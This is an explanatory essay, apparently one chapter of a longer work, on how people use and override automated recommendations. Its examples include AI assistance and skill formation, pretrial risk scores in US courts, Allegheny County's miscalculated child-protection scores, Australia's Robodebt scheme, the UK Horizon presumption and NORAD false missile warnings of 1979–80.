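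*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar experiment with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles unaided, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then unaided again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. They may already have been struggling, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between people randomly assigned to use AI or not.

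The participants in both experiments were learning a skill, while those in the colonoscopy studies were experts who might lose one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern in a wider range of controlled experiments. AI often improves immediate performance but leaves later unaided ability unchanged or lower, though the effects vary widely with how people use it. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning across society. Companies have records of how millions of people use their systems, but not of what those people could do without help.

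### From planted errors to daily work

Experimenters plant many errors because they need enough of them to measure their effect. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations were wrong. If each wrong recommendation lowers a doctor's score on that case by 28 points, as estimated above, and only one in 50 is wrong, the average loss over all cases is about half a point. Good advice in the other 49 cases could easily make up for that loss, but it would not help the patient who receives the wrong diagnosis.

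Experiments with many errors may also understate how likely people are to follow wrong advice when errors are rare, because someone who has seen a system succeed 49 times has less reason to check it the fiftieth time. But doctors at work can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for a test result, and they have more at stake than a score. An hour-long task cannot show which of these influences is stronger, or how either changes over months.

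Evidence from daily work is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not, so wholesale copying is unlikely. But they were looking for systematic differences between the two sets of notes, and a doctor who accepted one dangerous error in a hundred cases would hardly have changed the result.

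Neely proposes planting known errors in the ordinary work of people who supervise AI and measuring how many they catch. This would test them at their usual pace and workload. The institution would have to intercept every planted error they missed before it affected anyone, which is easier with an insurance claim than with an urgent prescription. The test would also be slow, because estimating the share they catch to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 planted errors, or 10,000 files if the institution plants one error in every 100.

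## Risk scores in courts and child protection

American courts and child protection agencies have used risk scores long enough for researchers to study how officials use them in daily work. A risk score estimates how likely something is to happen, such as a defendant missing a court date. Officials can usually depart from the score, and the value of involving them in the decision depends on whether their departures correct the score's errors or add new ones.

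### Why a formula can beat an expert

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of how well experts and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as which patients would recover and which prisoners would break parole. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. A 2006 meta-analysis covering 56 years of such research found that formulas had a modest advantage on average.

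Much of that advantage comes from consistency. A formula always gives the same fact the same weight, whereas the same judge treats cases differently from day to day, as the economist Sendhil Mullainathan notes. Suppose one defendant has a 20% chance of missing court and another has a 40% chance. A judge's estimates are right on average, but each is equally likely to be 15 points too high or 15 points too low. One time in four, the judge will put the first defendant at 35% and the second at 25%, and so detain the wrong one. A formula whose estimates were always 15 points too high would be off by just as much but would always rank the two correctly.

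Meehl also gave the classic reason for overriding a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the prediction. Facts like this are hard to distinguish from those that only seem important.

### How a court builds and uses a pretrial score

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that more than 40 jurisdictions have adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help with this decision. Its developers examined past cases to find which recorded facts were associated with missed court dates and new crimes, and assigned points to each fact. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) lists these facts, which include earlier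 convictions, missed court dates and prison or jail sentences. The PSA also uses age, but not race or gender.

The points produce one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. Local rules then turn these into a recommendation. Someone has to choose how high a risk justifies bail or detention, which is a value judgement. A lower threshold means fewer releases that end in a crime or a missed court date, but more restrictions on people who would have attended court and committed no crime.

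The scores are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools, which measured the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to cause trouble had a higher score than one who did not. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces the report that judges received in a large mid-Atlantic city with its own scoring tool. The report gives the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, along with information that the formula does not use, such as the defendant's address, race, gender and detailed charges. A pretrial officer can add concerns or recommend overriding the tool, which happened in about 8% of cases and nearly always in the harsher direction.

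A judge may use the recommendation mainly to settle doubtful cases. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defence wanted him released without payment. The official in charge said it was a close call, followed the PSA's recommendation and released him.

### What following an algorithm could achieve

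In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases in New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. With the same number of people in jail, crime by released defendants, which mainly meant missing court, could have fallen by up to 24.7%. Or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

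Such estimates are difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. They may look the same on paper as people who went free, but the judge may have jailed them because of something the records leave out, such as a threat made in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues relied on cases being assigned to strict and lenient judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, so they can use the model to pick the ten with the highest predicted risk and treat them as jailed. They then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. This method cannot cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tested a range of assumptions about them.

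The strict judges had jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, made better decisions than they did. This fits Meehl's explanation, since the model applied the judges' habits without their daily variation.

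Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction errors. Replacing human decisions with the algorithm's where those errors occurred improved the results, but replacing every decision did so only under some assumptions about the cost of crime and jail. The simulations also assume that the algorithm's choices take effect, whereas real judges can ignore them.

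### Kentucky and other places that introduced scores

Kentucky has required judges to use a risk assessment since 2011 (The Intercept, 2020). The economist Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* because she had found virtually no evidence of how such tools affected jail numbers, crime or racial disparities. If judges had followed the score, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

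Criminal Legal News reports that more than half of that gain had disappeared by 2016. Judges often disregarded the assessments, but changes in the law had also given them more freedom to do so.

A large Texas county had a similar experience. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared cases just before and just after the county introduced a score overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect was gone after two months. Results were better in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where MDRC found that the county released more defendants with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time and had already been using a different risk tool, so the score may not have caused these results.

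Recommendations can still sway individual decisions. Alex Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Their decisions changed even though the risk predictions did not (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that judges feel safer releasing someone when they can point to a recommendation if things go wrong. This is compatible with the small overall effect Stevenson found, because most cases are not marginal and a defendant given lenient bail might otherwise have paid for release.

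Albright found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes Albright's earlier finding that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after Kentucky introduced the score.

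### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab to test the PSA in a randomized trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they randomly selected half of the first hearings after an arrest. The court commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the scores and the recommendation only in those hearings. In all the hearings, the commissioner chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment.

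*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which found that the commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the others. There was also no clear difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

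Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not another. If so, even a perfect score could hardly have reduced crime, though it could have spared some people unnecessary bail payments.

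Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore examined the decisions themselves. They counted a decision as wrong if a defendant given a signature bond committed a new crime, or if a defendant given cash bail would not have committed one under a signature bond. Researchers cannot observe the second kind of error directly, but random assignment lets them compare how often it happens.

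Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants, of whom 750 would stay out of trouble under a signature bond. If the commissioner gives signature bonds to 600 of these 750 with the PSA and to 590 without it, then 150 people with the PSA and 160 without it get cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers do not know that the number is 750, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so they can calculate the difference of ten using only the defendants who received signature bonds.

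An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts used to calculate this table. The counts cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| Commissioner's decision | PSA not available | PSA available |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| More lenient than the recommendation | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
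| Harsher than the recommendation | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, so the 75% figure is a poor measure of how much the commissioner relied on the PSA. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. It made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions, either overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) had found tentative evidence in the same interim data that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men.

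Always following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the commissioner. Overall, the commissioner did better if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts the PSA uses to Llama 3, a large language model, and its decisions were also too harsh.

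### Judges who override the score

Angelova and colleagues reached a much less flattering conclusion about judges in the mid-Atlantic city they studied. They separated two reasons for overriding a score. A judge may agree with its ranking of defendants but want to release more or fewer of them, or may think the ranking itself is wrong. To measure only the second, they compared each judge with a rule that released the same share of defendants based on the score alone. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the rule released the 80% with the lowest scores. They used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

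About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the *Review of Economic Studies* version of the paper.

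The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information that the formula left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. The weaker judges also jailed more people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case where another defendant had been arrested for a violent offence while on release.

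A court would find it hard to give discretion only to judges who use it well. The better judges had similar experience and politics to the others, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people. Judging each judge by results would also be slow, because reliably distinguishing a misconduct rate of 16% from one of 18.4% takes nearly 4,000 released defendants in each group, by the standard formula.

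Outside pressure did not help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to deciding as they had before.

These results need not contradict those from Dane County, where the commissioner did better than the PSA, because the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as it stood, including its strictness, while Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness and tested only the ranking. A score can rank people better than a judge does and still come with a recommendation that is too harsh. The city's tool had also been developed and tested on local defendants, which may have made it more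 accurate than the PSA was in Dane County.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and find no evidence that judges rely on them too much. Many judges did not use sound advice, as happened with the Kenyan clinical officers and their red alerts. But most of these studies come from the United States, and most of the tools simply add up points. Judges might respond differently to a language model that gives fluent reasons.

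### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Workers at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records. The score estimates the risk that the county will later place the child outside the home or receive another report. If the placement score is 18 or more, workers need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

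The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the scores, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The fault created a real-life version of the experiments with planted errors, though most of the miscalculations were small.

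The workers had taken the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they investigated 71% of those with a correct placement score of at least 18, up from 58%.

They also resisted many of the software's errors. They investigated 66% of all reports that the software marked as needing approval to close, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the visits supported these choices, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

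The workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. More than half of the families the software had wrongly marked still faced an investigation. An error here means that the score differed from the one the tool should have calculated, and even that score was only a prediction about the child.

The workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the records behind the score, which helped them catch these errors. When the software treated part of a family's history as zero, the correct history was still in the county's database, so the worker's own reading of the case was a largely independent check on the calculation. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also had facts that the formula did not use, but some of these were useful and others were distractions, and the formula already used the remaining facts consistently.

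The errors also differed in kind. A careful reader can notice a miscalculated score because it conflicts with the records. But if a defendant with a correctly calculated 20% risk of missing court then misses it, nothing in the file would have shown this in advance. Judges, too, may be able to catch miscalculations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study in which judges tended to discount recommended sentences that were too long because of human error, though they were more likely to accept mistakenly short ones for violent offences.

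The Allegheny workers had learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same question about the people who would replace operators who had run plants by hand. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded the workers that they did not need to open the records.

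### Can overrides make an unfair score fairer?

Critics object that risk scores carry past discrimination into new decisions. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, Black defendants will have longer records and higher scores. A person who can override the score might correct for this.

Part of the dispute is about what fairness means. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those a score labels high-risk go on to reoffend, as do 10% of those it labels low-risk. If 400 people reoffend in the first group and 200 in the second, the score must label 600 people high-risk in the first and 200 in the second. Among those who do not reoffend, 40% of the first group receive the high-risk label, but only 10% of the second. While the groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment can make both the reliability of the labels and the rate of false alarms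 equal across them, unless the predictions are perfect.

Officials who override the score still face this conflict, and they may add other inequalities. In Kentucky, overrides widened the racial gap. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice led to longer sentences for Black defendants, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A better algorithm may improve fairness more than discretion does, since in simulations the model built by Kleinberg and colleagues could reduce both crime and racial disparities.

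Discretion does not always make matters worse. In Allegheny County, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom workers investigated narrowed slightly after the county introduced the tool, though the change was too small to rule out chance. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the few judges who outperformed the risk score were also fairer than the score.

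## Robodebt: welfare debts calculated without checking

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could check a doubtful score against the family's records. In the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the Australian government tried to save money by doing without staff to make such checks. Software estimated what people on benefits had earned, and the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, demanded money back from those who could not disprove the estimate.

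A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview of what happened.

### Income averaging

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that someone who loses a job gets help at once. Claimants report their earnings by the fortnight. Employers report pay to the tax office for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt combined the two kinds of record in four steps:

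1. The software compared the employer's total with what the person had reported to DHS.
2. If the two differed, DHS wrote to the person and told them to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. If the average in any fortnight was too high for the benefit the person had received, DHS treated the excess as a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty.

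Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. In January she starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, and she stops claiming. Her employer reports that she earned $26,000 in the financial year, which runs from July to June in Australia, but doesn't report when she started. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that claimants can earn $150 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

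| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights out of work | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $550 | None |
| Benefit due on actual pay | $550 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | $125 | No claim |

She truthfully reported no earnings while she was claiming, so the comparison produces a gap of $26,000. The software then spreads her pay over the whole year and calculates a debt of 13 × ($550 − $125) = $5,525. She owes nothing, but DHS demands $6,077.50, including the penalty.

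Averaging is accurate for a person who earned the same amount in every fortnight of the reported period. For people with irregular work, it tends to overstate what they owe, because they claim benefits in fortnights when they earn little, and averaging counts some of the pay from their better fortnights as income in the fortnights when they claimed.

### The staff checks and the burden of proof

DHS had compared its records with tax data for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff picked the roughly 20,000 files most likely to contain a large overpayment. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They used averages in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

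Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without an officer being involved. This was about 14 times as many files per year as before. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. But staff had already reviewed the files from those years that were most likely to show overpayments, so the remaining ones probably held fewer large debts. As with drug alerts, extending a check to cases where real problems are rarer raises the proportion of false alarms.

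The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, which determines who loses when evidence is missing. Suppose 100 people have a discrepancy in their records, and 30 of them were overpaid while 70 were not. Half of each group can no longer find their payslips, and nobody else has the records. DHS will fail to recover 15 real debts if it must prove each one, and will collect 35 false debts if people must disprove them. The burden of proof only determines which kind of error remains once the evidence is gone, but while the evidence still exists, it can prevent errors by giving one side a reason to find it.

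DHS asked claimants about earnings up to five years old, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, points out that DHS could have compelled employers to provide the documents. There is a reasonable case for asking claimants first, since they know when they worked and a letter costs less than an investigation, but DHS left them to find records that it was better able to obtain.

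Many people did not know they had anything to disprove. DHS sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. It deliberately left out the telephone number of the division responsible, so that people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. A false debt remained unless someone noticed the error and reversed it. If people with false debts replied no more often than others, at least about 60% of those debts would have remained uncorrected at this stage, however well DHS handled the replies.

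Even people who replied could end up with a debt. Some logged on and confirmed their employer's annual total because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Legal advice, complaints and the Ombudsman

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, DHS officials told ministers that Parliament would have to change the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way DHS assessed income would not change.

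In September 2016 DHS went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January the media were running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of their debts from debt collectors. One was about a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, explained the fault in averaging to the minister. Ministers answered that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed.

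The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, then examined the scheme. DSS gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer that DHS could use averages "as a last resort". The opinion cited no statute or case. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning and said, incorrectly, that DHS had since changed the process to address it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information.

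His investigation was a poor independent check because it relied on explanations from the departments he was investigating. His report also made matters worse, because ministers and officials kept citing it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one case at a time

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but the notices did not explain the calculation, so it was hard to understand a debt well enough to challenge it. Several tribunal members ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. One of them, Terry Carney, also held that claimants had no duty to produce payslips, according to The New Daily (2023). In his long experience, DHS had quickly appealed against rulings that threatened a major policy, but it never appealed against these rulings.

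DHS instead did what the tribunal ordered in each case and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, but The Canberra Times notes that an appeal to the next level would have made the cases public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, admitted she had never read a significant ruling from 2017.

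People who won their appeals stopped complaining, and the next person had to start from the beginning without knowing that anyone had won. An appeals system can therefore correct individual errors while helping to preserve the rule that causes them.

DSS missed another chance in August 2018, when outside solicitors sent it a draft opinion that the law did not permit this use of averages. It did not have the draft finalised or act on it. In 2019 two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court, and DHS tried to end the first case by recalculating the debt as zero. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded the second case, and on 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data, about five years after the first legal warning.

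In May 2020 the government scrapped what was left of the scheme and promised refunds. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The New Daily (2023) reports a minister's figure of 433,000 victims, which is probably higher because some people never paid what DHS demanded. By September 2019 the scheme had recovered $785 million at a cost of $606 million, so the refunds nearly equalled the amount recovered by then.

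### A calculation that worked as specified

Robodebt's core calculation was a division simple enough to do on paper. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the software as a rigid set of business rules that could take only predefined actions. The early online version had faults, such as sometimes counting earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But fixing every fault would still have left the woman in the example with the same false debt.

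DHS had also run a manual version in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when people did not respond. The false debts therefore came from this rule, and automation made it easy to apply to hundreds of thousands of people.

RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina, who blames people's poor judgement about the limits of the machine. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because some of the people responsible knew about the problem and went ahead. DSS's lawyers had identified the main limit before the scheme began.

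In most Robodebt cases no official made the decision, so the system was not decision support. Adding an official might have achieved little. An official who saw only the averaged figure would have approved the debt, much as the barcode scanner in San Francisco accepted 38½ tablets because they matched the order. The official would have needed the payslips to catch the error. DHS as an institution relied too much on the estimate, using it to establish debts when it was only good enough to justify asking questions.

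### Integrity findings and compensation

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. They included Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The agency's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell of DHS by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson of DSS by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison, although the Royal Commission had concluded that he failed to make sure Cabinet was properly informed.

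Neither official faces prosecution as a result of the investigation. The agency judged that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made to its investigators. A separate public service inquiry found in 2024 that Renée Leon, who headed DHS from September 2017, had broken public service rules 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice.

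These findings suggest that Robodebt was more than an error that nobody caught. Legal advice and outside reviews are designed mainly to catch honest mistakes, and they work badly when the people under review hide what they know.

The government settled a first class action in November 2020. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement, the largest in an Australian class action, which took the government's total cost above $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September Parliament passed a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, under which the compensation could have reduced people's welfare payments. About 125,000 people are eligible, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

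### Reforms of automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended repairs to most of the checks that had failed. Among other things, it called for:

- a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials, and publication of significant first-level rulings
- a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman
- a statement in every new budget proposal of whether it needs a change in the law
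- a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules
- a body with power to audit automated decisions.

The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, it had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman by March 2026.

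The framework for automated decisions has taken longer. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. An article republished by Kate Chaney MP (2026) says the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own version. Australia therefore still lacked a general law on automated government decisions, although the European Union has had rules on them for years.

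Agencies are automating more decisions. Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a bill that would allow automated decisions in the national disability insurance scheme with few safeguards. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) about newer automated assessments argues that a reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the same system decides again. If the fault lies in the system's rules, as it did in Robodebt, a second run will repeat the error.

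### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

In Britain, criminal courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, who run local post offices, after accounting software called Horizon wrongly showed money missing from their branches. Dillon reports more than 900 cases in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. Horizon's figures were wrong because the software was faulty, whereas Robodebt's software correctly carried out a bad rule. Under both systems, people had to disprove a computer's figure with evidence they could not easily get.

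A 1984 law required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this requirement served no useful purpose, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

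The presumption that a computer was working correctly saves time in routine cases, since few defendants have reason to doubt a shop's till. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that defendants who can't access the system are unlikely to find the evidence to rebut the presumption. A subpostmaster could see a shortfall on the screen but could not inspect the software that produced it. Parliament could keep the presumption for undisputed records but require the owner of a disputed system to disclose its known faults.

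The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on reform in January 2025. JUSTICE, a legal charity, briefed Parliament on an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). When the House of Lords returned to the subject on 10 March 2026, one member complained that the outcome left the "absurdity" of the legal presumption about computer evidence in place (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). In September 2026 the ministry still listed its request for views as closed, with no published outcome.

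## False missile warnings and decisions that cannot be reversed

The Australian government could refund money it had wrongly collected, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Commanders may start a nuclear war if they believe a false warning, or lose the weapons they would need to respond if they dismiss a real one. They also have little time to decide. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could have arrived much sooner.

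### How American officers checked a warning

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, assessed warnings at a command post inside a Colorado mountain. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes its two kinds of sensor: satellites that looked for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars that later tracked the missile itself. Other heat sources can resemble a rocket motor in satellite data but do not produce a moving object on radar, so the radars were a largely independent check.

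If the data were threatening or ambiguous, officers at four command posts conferred. Each level of conference brought in more senior people.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | 147 on possible threats, plus 3,703 routine ones |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
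| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 |

One of the four threat assessments took place on 3 October 1979, when a West Coast radar reported that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, was on the call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) recalls wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer was supposed to bring in the defense secretary, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

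### Training data on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos prepared for President Carter, explains that a test scenario had entered the live display.

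The staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that the warning was false. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers at both places had noticed discrepancies. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident.

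By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews also went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. But Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but he wrote this in a secret memo within two weeks of the event.

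In a handwritten reply to the explanation, recorded in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, Carter said he should have heard about the mistake immediately. His deputy national security adviser complained that it was "not possible to figure out what happened". Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

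### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still had its bomber crews start their engines so that they could escape if the attack was real. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines.

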